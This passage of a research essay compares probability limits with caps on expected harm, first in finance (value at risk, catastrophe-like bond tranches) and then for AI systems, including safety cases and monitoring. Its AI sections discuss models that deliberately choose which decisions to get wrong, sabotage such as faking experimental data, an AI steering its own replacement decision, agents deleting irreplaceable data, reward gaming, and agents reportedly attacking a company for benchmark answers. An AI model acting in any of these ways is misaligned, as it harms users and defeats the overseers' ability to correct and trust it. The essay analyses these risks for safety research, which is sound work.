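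This cap counts a dollar lost in a depression for more than a dollar lost in a boom, because the state price is higher in a depression. A safety limit would more likely weigh harms by their ordinary probabilities. *Comparison of Various Risk Measures for an Optimal Portfolio* (Meral, 2019) gives the solution for that case. It has the same three regions, but the formula in the worst one is W = I(y₁ξ − y₂). Subtracting y₂ gives the investor more wealth, but it matters less as ξ grows, and y₁ is higher than the corresponding number for an investor with no limit. The capped investor therefore still ends up poorer than the unlimited one in sufficiently extreme scenarios. With a cap of 1% of starting wealth and the parameters above, those scenarios have a total probability below one in a million, so the defect has little practical importance in this example.

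### How much larger the losses are

To compare the two kinds of limit, Basak and Shapiro take the scenarios that the investor with a probability limit leaves uninsured. They calculate the present value of that investor's shortfall there and divide it by the shortfall of an investor with a cap on expected loss in the same scenarios. The interest rate, price of risk and floor stay as they were. The permitted probability is 1%, 2.5% or 5%, the cap is 0.5%, 1% or 2% of starting wealth, the horizon is three, six or twelve months, and relative risk aversion is 0.5, 1 or 2 (logarithmic utility corresponds to 1). These are some of the ratios for a cap of 1%:

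| Risk aversion | Horizon | ε = 1% | ε = 2.5% | ε = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 2.01 | 2.56 | 3.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 year | 2.43 | 4.42 | 8.03 |
| 1 | 3 months | 1.52 | 1.57 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 1 year | 2.13 | 2.89 | 4.96 |
| 2 | 3 months | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1 year | 1.41 | 1.55 | 2.27 |

Across the 81 combinations, the ratio ranges from 1.01 to 16. It is at least 2 in 40 of them and above 10 in only two. The effect is strongest for investors who tolerate risk well and have a long horizon. A cap of 1% does not constrain the most cautious investors over three months, so that row in effect compares a probability limit with no limit.

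The size of the ratio also depends on how strict the cap is. The ratio of 16 comes from comparing a loose probability limit of 5% with a tight cap of 0.5%, and any tight limit would look good in that comparison. A fairer test pairs limits that allow about the same total loss. For logarithmic utility and three months, probability limits of 1%, 2.5% and 5% lead to losses with a present value of 0.5%, 1.1% and 1.7% of starting wealth. Pairing each with the nearest cap gives ratios of 1.96, 1.57 and 1.31. The investor with the probability limit takes the entire loss in the worst scenarios, while the investor with the cap spreads it more widely. Replacing the probability limit with the cap would therefore reduce the worst losses by roughly a quarter to a half.

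Across the same combinations, an investor under a probability limit loses only 1% to 10% more in the worst scenarios than an unconstrained investor. The differences reported above are much larger, but they don't measure whether a probability limit is worse than no limit.

The limit also helps a lot outside those scenarios. In the one-year example, it reduces the probability of ending below the floor from 28% to 1%, and the expected shortfall from 5.1 cents per dollar invested to 0.5 cents. An investor who cared about the average shortfall would welcome the limit, but a regulator might not, because it increases the largest losses, which Basak and Shapiro point out are the most likely to cause credit and solvency problems.

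A probability limit can enlarge the worst losses. In this model it enlarges them only slightly, and its larger fault is that it barely restrains them. But the model's investor has strong reasons to avoid a large loss, because the money is their own and their utility becomes infinitely steep as their wealth approaches zero. The 10% figure should therefore not reassure anyone about an agent that lacks those reasons.

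### Limits that someone checks repeatedly

Basak and Shapiro's investor is checked against the limit only once, at the end of the year, whereas banks recalculate value at risk far more often. In *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008) argue that such limits have a bad reputation because of models that are static or dynamically inconsistent. In their model, a trader has to meet the limit continuously as conditions change, and they find that the earlier concerns do not apply.

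How that model calculates risk helps to explain the difference. *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in non-concave optimization* (Chen, Stadje and Zhang, 2020) describes each check as assuming that the trader will keep the same portfolio weights over the period it covers. A trader with fixed weights cannot insure some scenarios and leave others uninsured. They can only take more or less risk overall, and taking less reduces both common and extreme losses. A cap on one percentile of the losses then effectively caps the whole distribution, which would explain why Cuoco and colleagues find that limits on value at risk and on the tail average lead to the same strategy.

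Repeating the limit seems to help less on its own. Basak and Shapiro report that the best policy kept the same structure when they applied their limit several times in succession. Chen and colleagues cite numerical work by Shi and Werker in which more frequent checks greatly reduced the difference between caps on value at risk and caps on expected loss in the worst scenarios. *Portfolio management with dynamic risk limits*, a thesis on the same question, adds a check at an intermediate date. This reduced the risks managers took in extreme conditions under both kinds of cap, but repeated caps on expected loss still worked better.

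For an AI system, the reply of Cuoco and colleagues would hold if every available action led to the same pattern of harms and differed only in scale. A guardrail that checked each action would then limit severity too. But if a system can choose between a one-hour outage and a ten-hour outage with the same probability, its actions differ in more than scale, and checking it every minute would not change that.

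### Sudden crashes and effects on the whole market

Prices in Basak and Shapiro's model move smoothly. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options*, an unfinished draft by Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013), adds sudden crashes and lets the investor trade options to manage them. If the market charges a high premium for protection against crashes, the constrained investor moves closer to full insurance. Halfway through the year, this investor is richer than the unconstrained one in more of the bad scenarios than before. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou conclude that crash risk eases the problem.

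At the end of the year, however, the three regions remain, and whether the problem has eased depends on the measure. In one of the draft's cases, market prices treat crashes as twice as frequent as they really are. By the draft's figures, an investor with logarithmic utility and a 1% limit then has only 75% of the unconstrained investor's wealth in the worst scenarios, compared with 89% when there is no crash premium. But at the mildest of those scenarios, the constrained investor's shortfall below the floor is about 6% larger than the unconstrained investor's, compared with 11% without the premium, mainly because the unconstrained investor has already lost more than 80% of their money there and has little left to lose.

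Investors who follow the same limit can also change the market in which they trade. Basak and Shapiro extend their model to a whole economy and find that constrained investors make stock prices less volatile in good times and more volatile in bad times, when many of them buy stocks hoping to get back to the floor. They suggest that this might help explain the heavy losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998.

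Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, reach a more favorable conclusion with a modified version of the model. They put half of the investors under a limit and match the behavior of dividends to American stock data from 1980 to 1999. In most cases, volatility falls and severe losses become less likely for the market as a whole. But a loose limit of 5% makes annual returns below −25% more likely than in a market without limits. A limit of 1% does the same for returns below −30% if the floor is very high, at 99% of starting wealth. The tail also becomes heavier if investors spend much of their wealth along the way, because the floor is then harder to reach.

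### Bonds that default only in the worst times

Markets also offer a test of selection in which no one chooses the severity. A credit rating summarizes a bond's probability of default or its expected loss, but not the economic conditions in which it would default. Many insurers and pension funds are allowed to hold only highly rated securities, which in effect limits the probability of default on each bond they buy. In *Economic Catastrophe Bonds*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) asked what kind of bond is cheapest for a seller to supply to such buyers.

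Two one-year bonds each pay one dollar with a probability of 99% and nothing otherwise. The first defaults at random, and the second defaults in the worst 1% of scenarios. With the state prices from the one-year example, the first is worth 94.2 cents and the second 92.6 cents. The first should yield about 1 percentage point more than a safe bond, and the second about 2.7 points more. A buyer who looked only at the probability of default would pay the same for both.

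Coval and colleagues prove that, for a given probability of default, the least valuable bond, which they call the cheapest to supply, is the one that defaults in the worst scenarios. If state prices are those of Basak and Shapiro's model, this bond defaults in the same scenarios that the investor with a probability limit leaves uninsured. In both cases, the reason is that a promise to pay in those scenarios costs the most to keep.

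No ordinary company's bond has this pattern, because companies also fail through bad management or bad luck when the economy is healthy. But a bank can create something close to it by pooling the debts of many companies and selling claims on the pool, called tranches, that are ranked by priority. Buyers of the 7–10% tranche, for example, lose nothing until losses on the pool reach 7%, and lose everything once losses reach 10%.

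In a large pool, the misfortunes of individual companies average out, so losses are likely to reach a senior tranche only when the whole economy is in trouble. Coval and colleagues show that if the seller adjusts the tranche to keep its probability of default constant as the pool grows, the tranche steadily loses value. In the limit of an infinitely diversified pool, it becomes the cheapest bond to supply at that probability of default. Diversification here moves a fixed amount of default risk into the worst scenarios, although it usually makes an investment safer.

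#### Testing the prices

To find out whether buyers were paid for this risk, Coval and colleagues compared tranche prices with the prices of stock-market options between September 2004 and September 2007. The pool was the CDX index, which covers the debt of 125 American companies with good credit ratings, and the measure of economic conditions was the return of the S&P 500 over five years. The method had several steps:

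1. They extracted state prices from five-year options on the S&P 500. Options with neighboring strike prices can be combined into a bet that pays only if the index ends near a particular level, and the cost of that bet gives the state price.
2. They modeled each company's assets as moving partly with the market and partly on their own, with a default if the assets ended below the company's debt.
3. Each day, they chose the parameters so that the model reproduced the market's price for insuring the whole index, along with typical figures for how strongly the companies' shares moved with the market and with one another.
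4. They simulated the losses on the pool 10,000 times for each possible market return, worked out what each tranche would pay, and valued the payments at the state prices.

The result was a fair yield for each tranche, which could be compared with the yield that buyers actually received. *On the Relative Pricing of long Maturity S&P 500 Index Options* (Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang, 2010) reports, in a summary of the benchmark results, that buyers received about half of the extra yield that the model required on the 3–7% tranche, a quarter on the 7–10% tranche, a fifth on the 10–15% tranche and a third on the 15–30% tranche. Buyers of the 0–3% tranche, who take the first losses, received more than the model required. Their losses come mainly from the troubles of individual companies, which can occur in any economy.

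The senior tranches paid about as much as ordinary corporate bonds with similar expected losses. Coval and colleagues take this as a sign that buyers priced the tranches by rating, and either overlooked the difference in when losses would occur or had to hold highly rated securities regardless.

The calculation is weakest in how it prices extreme scenarios. The option quotes covered strike prices only from 70% to 130% of the index's forward price, but the senior tranches depend on much larger falls. Coval and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with the state prices for falls of more than 60% set to zero, as if insurance against them were free. The tranches between 3% and 15% still paid too little. An exaggerated fear of total collapse therefore cannot explain the whole result, although this check does not test the rest of the model.

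#### Whether buyers were really underpaid

Collin-Dufresne and colleagues dispute the finding. They consider it surprising that traders in this market, who are generally regarded as sophisticated, would accept so much risk without fair pay, and they think the problem is in the model. Coval and colleagues matched only the price of five-year insurance on the index, and allowed defaults only at the end of the five years. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues also matched the prices for shorter periods, which requires the model to include sudden failures of individual companies.

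This makes some defaults come earlier, which raises the fair yield of the 0–3% tranche because buyers of insurance on it pay less after each default. It also makes more of the total risk specific to individual companies and less of it shared across the economy. Losses on a pool of 125 companies then stay closer to their average, which was below 3%, so they reach the senior tranches less often. Since both models must match the same total price for the index, a higher fair yield on the first losses means a lower one on the rest. With these changes, the model fits tranche prices well both before and during the financial crisis.

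Collin-Dufresne and colleagues found that traded options contain too little information about catastrophic crashes to determine the price of that risk, so they fitted that part of their model to the price of the most senior tranche. The model's fit to the other tranches is a real test, but it cannot show that buyers of the most senior tranche were paid fairly. Seo and Wachter's *Do Rare Events Explain CDX Tranche Spreads?* also supports the view that the markets were consistent. Its model, in which the probability of an economic disaster changes over time, explains the prices of senior tranches and stock-index options together.

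The evidence that buyers overlooked the timing of defaults is therefore contested. All sides accept that timing affects a bond's value, but they disagree about how much of the tranches' risk came from the economy as a whole and whether the price reflected it. If buyers did demand fair compensation for that risk, they must have considered more than the probability of default, which can be the same for a bond that fails at random and one that fails in a depression.

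## When the AI chooses which of its failures occur

The investor in Basak and Shapiro's model accepts being poor in a depression because that is when protection costs the most, not because the investor wants to be poor then. An AI system with its own aims might want a particular harm, and it would then choose its failures because of the damage they do.

### Three sources of failure

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone does not show whether an agent fails predictably on certain tasks or at random. It also does not show whether an error was a harmless formatting mistake or the deletion of files.

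Errors may occur by chance. In that case, the AI tries to act safely everywhere but sometimes fails, and it is no more likely to fail when the stakes are high. Errors may also come from indifference, as with the optimizer in the selection rule, which fails wherever failure earns the most reward, regardless of the harm. Or they may come from intent, where the AI wants certain harms to happen, so the harm is part of what it gains by failing.

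Suppose an AI system makes a million decisions with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, or 100 errors. In 100 of the decisions, an error costs a million units. In the other 999,900, it costs one unit. (These numbers are invented.)

If errors occur by chance, the expected harm is about 10,100 units, of which the important decisions contribute 100 × 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 10,000 and the rest about 100. There is a 99% chance that no important decision goes wrong, in which case the errors cause only about 100 units of harm. An AI that intends to do as much damage as possible makes all 100 of its errors in the important decisions and causes 100 million units of harm. That is about 9,900 times the expected harm from chance errors, close to the maximum factor of 1/ε, which is 10,000 here.

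| Source of the errors | Expected errors in important decisions | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 0.01 | 10,100 |
| Indifference, if shortcuts pay most in routine decisions | 0 | 100 |
| Indifference, if shortcuts pay most in important decisions | 100 | 100 million |
| Intent to do the most damage | 100 | 100 million |

An AI that is indifferent to harm can therefore cause as much expected harm as one that intends it, or less than random failures would, depending on which failures benefit the AI. Indifference also leaves the designer more options than intent does. For example, the designer can penalize harm in the AI's objective, which removed most of the expected harm in the five-scenario example. If the AI wants the harm, it automatically gains more from more harmful failures, and a penalty in its official objective may not change what it wants.

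The AI doesn't need to know exactly which decisions are important. If it can only narrow them down to a group of 1,000 that includes all 100 important ones, and it makes its errors at random within that group, about ten important decisions go wrong and the total harm is about 10 million. If the group contains 10,000 decisions, one important decision goes wrong on average, and the harm is still about 100 times that of chance errors.

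A stricter limit reduces the expected damage from chosen errors, but to bring it down to 10,100, the developer would have to lower the permitted error rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100 million.

An AI might also care about a single decision, such as whether its developer replaces it with another system, rather than about causing the most total harm. If errors occurred at random, that decision would go wrong one time in 10,000. An AI that wanted it to go wrong could ensure that it did with one of its 100 errors, even if the other 99 were harmless.

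### Low stakes

Choosing the errors is only worthwhile if some decisions matter much more than others. In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a "low-stakes" setting, where no single decision matters much. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues summarize the definition in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). Let ρ be the most value that any single decision can lose compared with the best alternative, and let k be the delay before the developers can retrain the system on its recent decisions. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small relative to the total value at stake, so that a few bad decisions cannot do much damage before the developers correct the system.

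If no decision can cause more than ρ units of harm, then T decisions with an average error rate of ε cause at most ρεT units, regardless of how the errors are chosen. Limiting the average error rate is therefore enough to limit the total harm. Suppose the developer in the example gives the 100 important decisions to people. The AI keeps 999,900 decisions in which an error causes one unit of harm, so its errors cause about 100 units in total, whether they happen by chance or on purpose.

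Retraining deals with the separate risk that the AI's behavior will get worse when its circumstances change. In a low-stakes setting, the developers can let this happen, collect the new decisions and train on them. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system could then be as low as O(ρk√T), where O means "up to a constant factor". This total grows with the square root of T, the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks as T increases.

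If the constant is 1, ρ is one unit and k is ten decisions, the bound on the loss over a million decisions is 10,000 units, or 0.01 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it falls to 0.001 per decision. But if ρ is a million units, as it is when the AI also makes the important decisions, the bound for a million decisions is 10 billion units, which is useless because the whole example has about 101 million units at stake.

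All this assumes that the total harm from errors is the sum of the harm each does alone. But several errors that are harmless on their own might be harmful together. Buhl and colleagues deal with this in their safety case by asking how many errors a disaster would require.

### The debate safety case

A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, sketch one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in an offline data center. Developers send it a question, and after a fixed period, such as 12 hours, it sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data center. The threat that Buhl and colleagues examine in detail is sabotage, such as faking experimental data.

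The developers train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct, and a simulated human judge decides who wins. The aim is a game in which honesty is the best strategy for both sides. The safety case then makes four main claims:

1. Training has taught the systems to play the game about as well as possible.
2. Systems that play this well make mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
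3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate from rising above ε, which is somewhat higher than ε′.
4. A system with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Claims 1 to 3 establish an error rate. Claim 4 does not follow from them, so the developer has to support it with separate evidence about the data center and the tasks. A probability limit alone includes no equivalent of Claim 4.

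Buhl and colleagues defend claim 4 using pessimistic assumptions. They worry mainly that the agent might deliberately produce harmful outputs in exactly the cases where the judging is unreliable, so that the remaining errors form a coordinated plan. They have no good way to tell where the judging fails or what the resulting errors would do, so they treat every error as the worst possible one, as if an extremely competent adversary had chosen it. In the example of a million decisions, this means planning for a harm of 100 million instead of 10,100.

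#### How many errors a disaster needs

Z is the smallest number of individually bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. The developer has to show that Z is large and that the agent cannot make Z errors in one run. To help with this, the agent has no outside connection, resets prevent it from building on earlier runs, and the developers use a finished paper only if it passes several further debates.

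The necessary calculation uses the error rate, the number of actions in a run, and Z, the number of bad actions that sabotage takes. Suppose the error rate is 1 in 10,000, a run has 10,000 actions, and Z is ten. The agent then makes one error per run on average. If errors are independent, the probability of ten or more in the same run is about one in nine million.

An average error rate doesn't make errors independent, though. An agent that made ten errors in one run out of ten, and none in the others, would also average one error per run. Without independence, we can only say that the probability of at least Z errors is no higher than the expected number of errors divided by Z (Markov's inequality). For ten errors, that limit is 10%. The error rate must therefore hold within every run, which limits an agent that takes 10,000 actions per run to one error. Buhl and colleagues similarly warn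 that the argument works only if the runs are isolated and the agent cannot coordinate across them.

#### The bound on the total loss

The argument so far treats outcomes as either acceptable or unacceptable. For losses that come in degrees, Buhl and colleagues suggest a different bound on the total loss compared with an aligned system:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The first term is the loss while the system adapts, as in Christiano's setting. The second is the loss from errors that remain after training, counting each at the maximum loss ρ. For a million decisions and an ε′ of 1 in 10,000, the second term is 100 units if ρ is one unit, and 100 million if ρ is a million. These match the figures for chosen errors in the example, where the loss was 100 units with human control of the important decisions and 100 million without it.

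The second term grows in proportion to T, so experience alone never brings the average loss per decision below about ρε′. A developer can reduce ρε′ by making errors rarer, which is all a probability limit does, or by making the worst error less harmful, as the offline data center does.

Buhl and colleagues do not claim that the whole argument is strong with current techniques. Even if it were, Z could change, because training during deployment might make the agent more capable, so that sabotage takes fewer actions. Many statements that are slightly misleading but not false might also do harm over a long period without counting as errors.

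### High stakes

If a single decision can be disastrous, claim 4 is false by definition. Claim 3 also fails, because it relies on letting the system make mistakes and retraining it afterwards. Buhl and colleagues expect the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be in low-stakes settings. They still see a use for the safety case, because a carefully confined early system might do the alignment research needed to make later ones safe.

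They also hope developers can extend it by applying debate to proposed actions before the system takes any of them. They think this might be enough to repair claim 3 and would partly repair claim 4. They also hope that evidence for a low error rate would support conclusions beyond the rate itself. If a theorem showed that a system errs in at most a fraction ε of cases, they would give significant weight to the possibility that it is not badly misaligned at all. They also think it plausible that human judges make fewer mistakes where mistakes are more serious, so that the remaining errors do little harm.

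The suggestion about misalignment is a reasonable guess about how training works, but it doesn't follow from the error rate, because an AI that errs by chance and one that errs on purpose can have the same rate. Evidence about which decisions go wrong would be more informative than a lower number of errors.

The suggestion about human judges supports a claim about average errors better than a claim about chosen ones, though it has some appeal because people usually take more care when more is at stake. When an AI chooses its errors intentionally, the worst error that gets through matters much more than the typical one. Suppose the judges in the example reliably prevent errors in 99 of the 100 important decisions. Chance errors would then cause an expected loss of about 200 units, but an AI that knew which important decision remained could still cause a loss of a million units.

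There is some evidence about which errors get past weaker checks. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analyzed 2,518 runs in which AI agents wrote software, operated computers or did scientific data analysis, and found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and most were highly destructive operations on files, data or databases. Some occurred in runs that the benchmark scored as successful. In one of these, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted a directory that held the only copy of a long experiment. Benchmarks of this kind check only the final result, so they are a much weaker safeguard than debate, but the errors they missed were serious.

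### Whether a true bound already covers intended harm

Someone who favors a probability limit could reply that the AI's motives make no difference. In the guardrail proposals, H equals 1 whenever the AI violates the specification, whether by accident or on purpose. If the probability that H = 1 really is at most ε, even an AI that wants this harm above everything else has at most that chance of causing it.

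The reply is correct, and it shows that a true bound is worth having. If the probability of harm is at most one in a million, even an AI determined to cause harm will almost always fail. A record of past accidents doesn't give the same assurance, because it may be weak evidence of what an AI would do on purpose.

The possible harm also depends on which event the bound covers. In the example, the limit applied to the average decision, so an AI that intended harm could be certain to get every important decision wrong. Suppose the designer instead defines the harm event as "at least one important decision goes wrong" and limits its probability over all one million decisions to 1 in 10,000. The AI's most harmful plan is then to get all 100 important decisions wrong with probability 1 in 10,000, and otherwise do no harm. This reduces the expected harm from 100 million to 10,000.

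But an AI that errs by chance and has the same probability of the harm event would almost always get only one important decision wrong. The expected harm from those decisions would be about 100 units. An AI that errs on purpose still does 100 times as much expected harm at the same probability of the harm event, because errors after the first don't count toward the limit.

The difference can be larger still when accidents vary widely in size. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), heavy-tailed severity is common among AI agents, meaning most failures are benign but some are catastrophic. Take a chatbot for which the harm event is severe harm to at least 100 users, and suppose that accidents at least ten times as large are a hundredth as likely. The average accident then harms 200 users, and only one in 10,000 harms 10,000 or more. An AI that wanted to harm as many people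 as possible would try for the largest number every time, and it could still satisfy the same limit on the probability of the harm event.

The bound does not protect any particular target, either. In the power grid example, policy C saved its outages for election days. A guardrail that recalculates the probability before each action would do better, provided it accounts for the date, because it would have to approve the action on election day itself.

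### Whether AI errors are systematic

If present errors are mostly accidents, the figures for chance are a better guide to current systems than the figures for intent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how consistent AI errors are. They gave models the same question or task at least 30 times in most experiments and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

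If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, all of its error is bias. When a model's answers vary, part of its error is variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when all the errors are consistent, to 1, when none of them are.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all now well behind the frontier. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, real software problems and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being switched off. They also trained small models to imitate an optimizer step by step.

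In every setting, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers that took longer than the median were about as accurate as the rest, but their errors were more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models had less incoherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as models got larger.

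Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of an unintended goal. In their revised summary, they call the result on long tasks their most robust finding and describe the relationship with model size as inconsistent.

#### What the measure leaves out

The conclusion about accidents goes well beyond the measurements. RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* mainly objects that error-incoherence is a ratio, so a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias scores as highly incoherent, even though it hardly ever errs and may be very good at pursuing a goal. RobertM also argues that small models in the imitation task had a large bias because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing a different goal. A reply on behalf of the researchers accepted some of the criticism. It said that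 they had measured only whether errors are consistent across repeated attempts, and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment.

The formula for the software tasks has a related problem. Suppose a model's code passes a certain test in a fraction p of runs. The error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence on a single test is the variance divided by the error, which equals p, the pass rate. A model that fails the test once in 10,000 runs therefore scores 0.9999 whatever the reason for the failure, so a high score cannot show that rare failures are accidents.

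Even the finding about long reasoning has another possible explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can, so the pattern might come from the questions instead of the models. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* conjectures that many of the errors occur because a model loses track of information it had earlier, and that few come from wrong values, but it reports no test.

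Hägele and colleagues make an exception for badly chosen training objectives. They divide bias into the model's average deviation from its training objective and the objective's deviation from what the developers wanted. They believe the objective was not seriously wrong in any of their tasks, because the tasks had clear correct answers. Where the objective is wrong, they worry that the second part of the bias will dominate as models become more capable and the other errors disappear. The AI would then fail through indifference, competently pursuing an objective that gives no weight to the harm.

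#### Later evidence

Newer models are still inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Each model attempted each task five times. If it succeeded in a fraction p of attempts, its consistency was (2p − 1)², which was 1 if it always succeeded or always failed and 0 if it succeeded half the time. Consistency was low in all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In the customer service tests, serious rule violations were rare. The low consistency suggests that chance still plays a large part in ordinary errors.

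The errors are not independent, however. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step but 40.4% after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If the software figures applied at every step, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong overall, and four more errors would immediately follow a given error 2.7% of the time. With independent errors at the same overall rate, that would happen about five times in a million. Some of the clustering may arise because certain runs are harder throughout, but whatever its cause, it matters for a safety case that relies on a disaster needing Z errors.

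This clustering does not require intent, and most of it probably comes from an agent building on its own mistake. Failures can also have a common target. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation coordinated with one another, and about 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face in search of benchmark solutions (Hochberg, 2026, *Fixed or just hidden?*). The agents were trying to get a higher score, so this looks more like indifference to the harm than a wish to cause it. But if their errors had been independent and random, 700 simultaneous failures against the same company would have been practically impossible.

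## Reasons for limiting probability and leaving severity out

Designers who propose a plain probability limit know that harms differ in size. Four arguments could justify leaving that difference out of the limit, though some are much better than others.

### Defining harm as the worst outcome

If the harm event is the worst thing that could happen, there are no degrees of severity left to limit. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* takes roughly this approach, defining catastrophic behavior as behavior that must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth is catastrophic by this definition, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is only undesirable. A yes-or-no limit loses nothing if no harm is worse than the harm event and other rules cover lesser harms. Selection hardly matters either, because the destruction of all life is about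 equally bad on any day.

A high bar also has practical advantages. An engineering assistant can be useful without ever suggesting a doomsday device, but a self-driving car might be unable to drive at all if it had to rule out any chance of hitting someone. The Center also argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for an AI to take by chance. An AI that only pretends to be harmless should therefore be much more likely to cause a catastrophe than one that is harmless, and even a rough estimate of that probability could be enough to tell them apart.

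The trouble is that the limit then permits every lesser disaster. Let M be the greatest possible harm. A policy that meets the limit does at most ℓ units of harm with probability at least 1 − ε, and at most M otherwise, so:

E[L] ≤ (1 − ε)·ℓ + ε·M.

Suppose L counts deaths and M is 8 billion. If the harm event is the death of everyone, ℓ is just under 8 billion, and a plan that kills 7 billion people for certain meets the limit. If the harm event is more than 100 deaths and ε is one in a million, the most expected harm the limit allows is about 8,100 deaths. This limit protects people far better, but 8,000 of those deaths come from the second term, which depends on how bad the failures are. The severity gap closes only when M is close to ℓ and harms below ℓ are tolerable. That is roughly true of Ono and Williams's underwater vehicle, where any collision means the loss of about one vehicle.

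### A specification that can be fully satisfied

Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification's values to be bounded so that a system can satisfy it completely and has less pressure to optimize further. They worry about Goodhart's law, under which a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop tracking it once a powerful system optimizes for it. For example, an AI that has to make the probability of a power outage as small as possible can always try to lower it further. After repairing the equipment, it might lower the probability slightly more by locking the engineers out of the control room. If it only has to keep the probability below 0.001, it can stop once it reaches that level.

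A probability limit meets this requirement, but so does a cap on severity. The designer can give a value of 1 to policies that keep the expected damage below 40 home-hours a day and 0 to the rest, even if the damage itself has no upper bound. Both limits meet the requirement because they set a cap instead of a quantity to minimize, so the argument isn't a reason to limit probability rather than severity.

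The one real difference between limiting probability and capping expected harm is that, under some world models, no policy can meet the cap. Suppose every available action does 2 units of harm with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected harm, so the total is infinite. The probability of more than 1,000 units is still only about 0.002, which a probability limit could allow. The designer can solve the problem by setting a maximum and counting any larger harm as equal to it. With a maximum of 2²⁰, or about a million units, the expected harm is 21. Like a probability limit, the cap then ignores differences in severity, but only among harms above about a million units.

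Under either kind of cap, an optimizer still selects the plan that earns the most reward within the limit, and it gains no reward by being safer than the limit requires. Under a probability limit, this pressure can make failures more severe. A cap on expected harm would restrict that increase, so the concern about optimization pressure is, if anything, a reason to add one.

### Whether anyone can estimate severity

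A limit is of little use if nobody can check whether a system meets it, and frequencies are easier to check than severities because checking them only requires counting. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often the replies fell into each of 20 categories of misbehavior. They then compared these rates with those in real conversations after release. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, where the predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2.

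Average severity can depend heavily on events that are too rare to appear in the data. Suppose an incident counts as harm if it affects at least 100 users, and each tenfold increase in the minimum number of users affected makes incidents 16 times rarer. About a quarter of the average severity then comes from incidents that affect at least 100,000 users, although only about one in 4,000 harmful incidents is that large. A record of 1,000 harmful incidents is enough to estimate how often harm occurs to within about 3%, but there is a 78% chance that it contains no incidents affecting at least 100,000 users.

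For the worst outcomes, even the frequency is hard to estimate. The Alignment Research Center points out that billions of samples might not include one catastrophe, and that no efficient method is likely to give accurate estimates for every program. It hopes to find warning signs in a network's internal structure instead. For example, if a catastrophe requires 20 features to be active at once, and each is independently active 1% of the time, the estimated probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too low to measure by sampling.

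Researchers have made limited progress on such methods. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in small models. Importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause the event and then corrects for the bias, worked best. But according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), one version of it often finds no triggering input for the rarest events and so estimates their probability as zero. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, avoid sampling by calculating how the distribution of inputs changes from layer to layer. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, they estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. However,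 the method has good guarantees only for networks with random weights, and deployed AIs have trained weights.

These difficulties also count against a probability limit, since someone has to establish that P(harm) is at most ε. They also don't explain why a designer should discard severity information that is already available. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge that scores each answer's harmfulness as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counted every answer scoring at least 0.75 as harmful. By drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting them, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. If the score replaced the yes-or-no verdict in their formula, the same samples would give an estimate of the average score.

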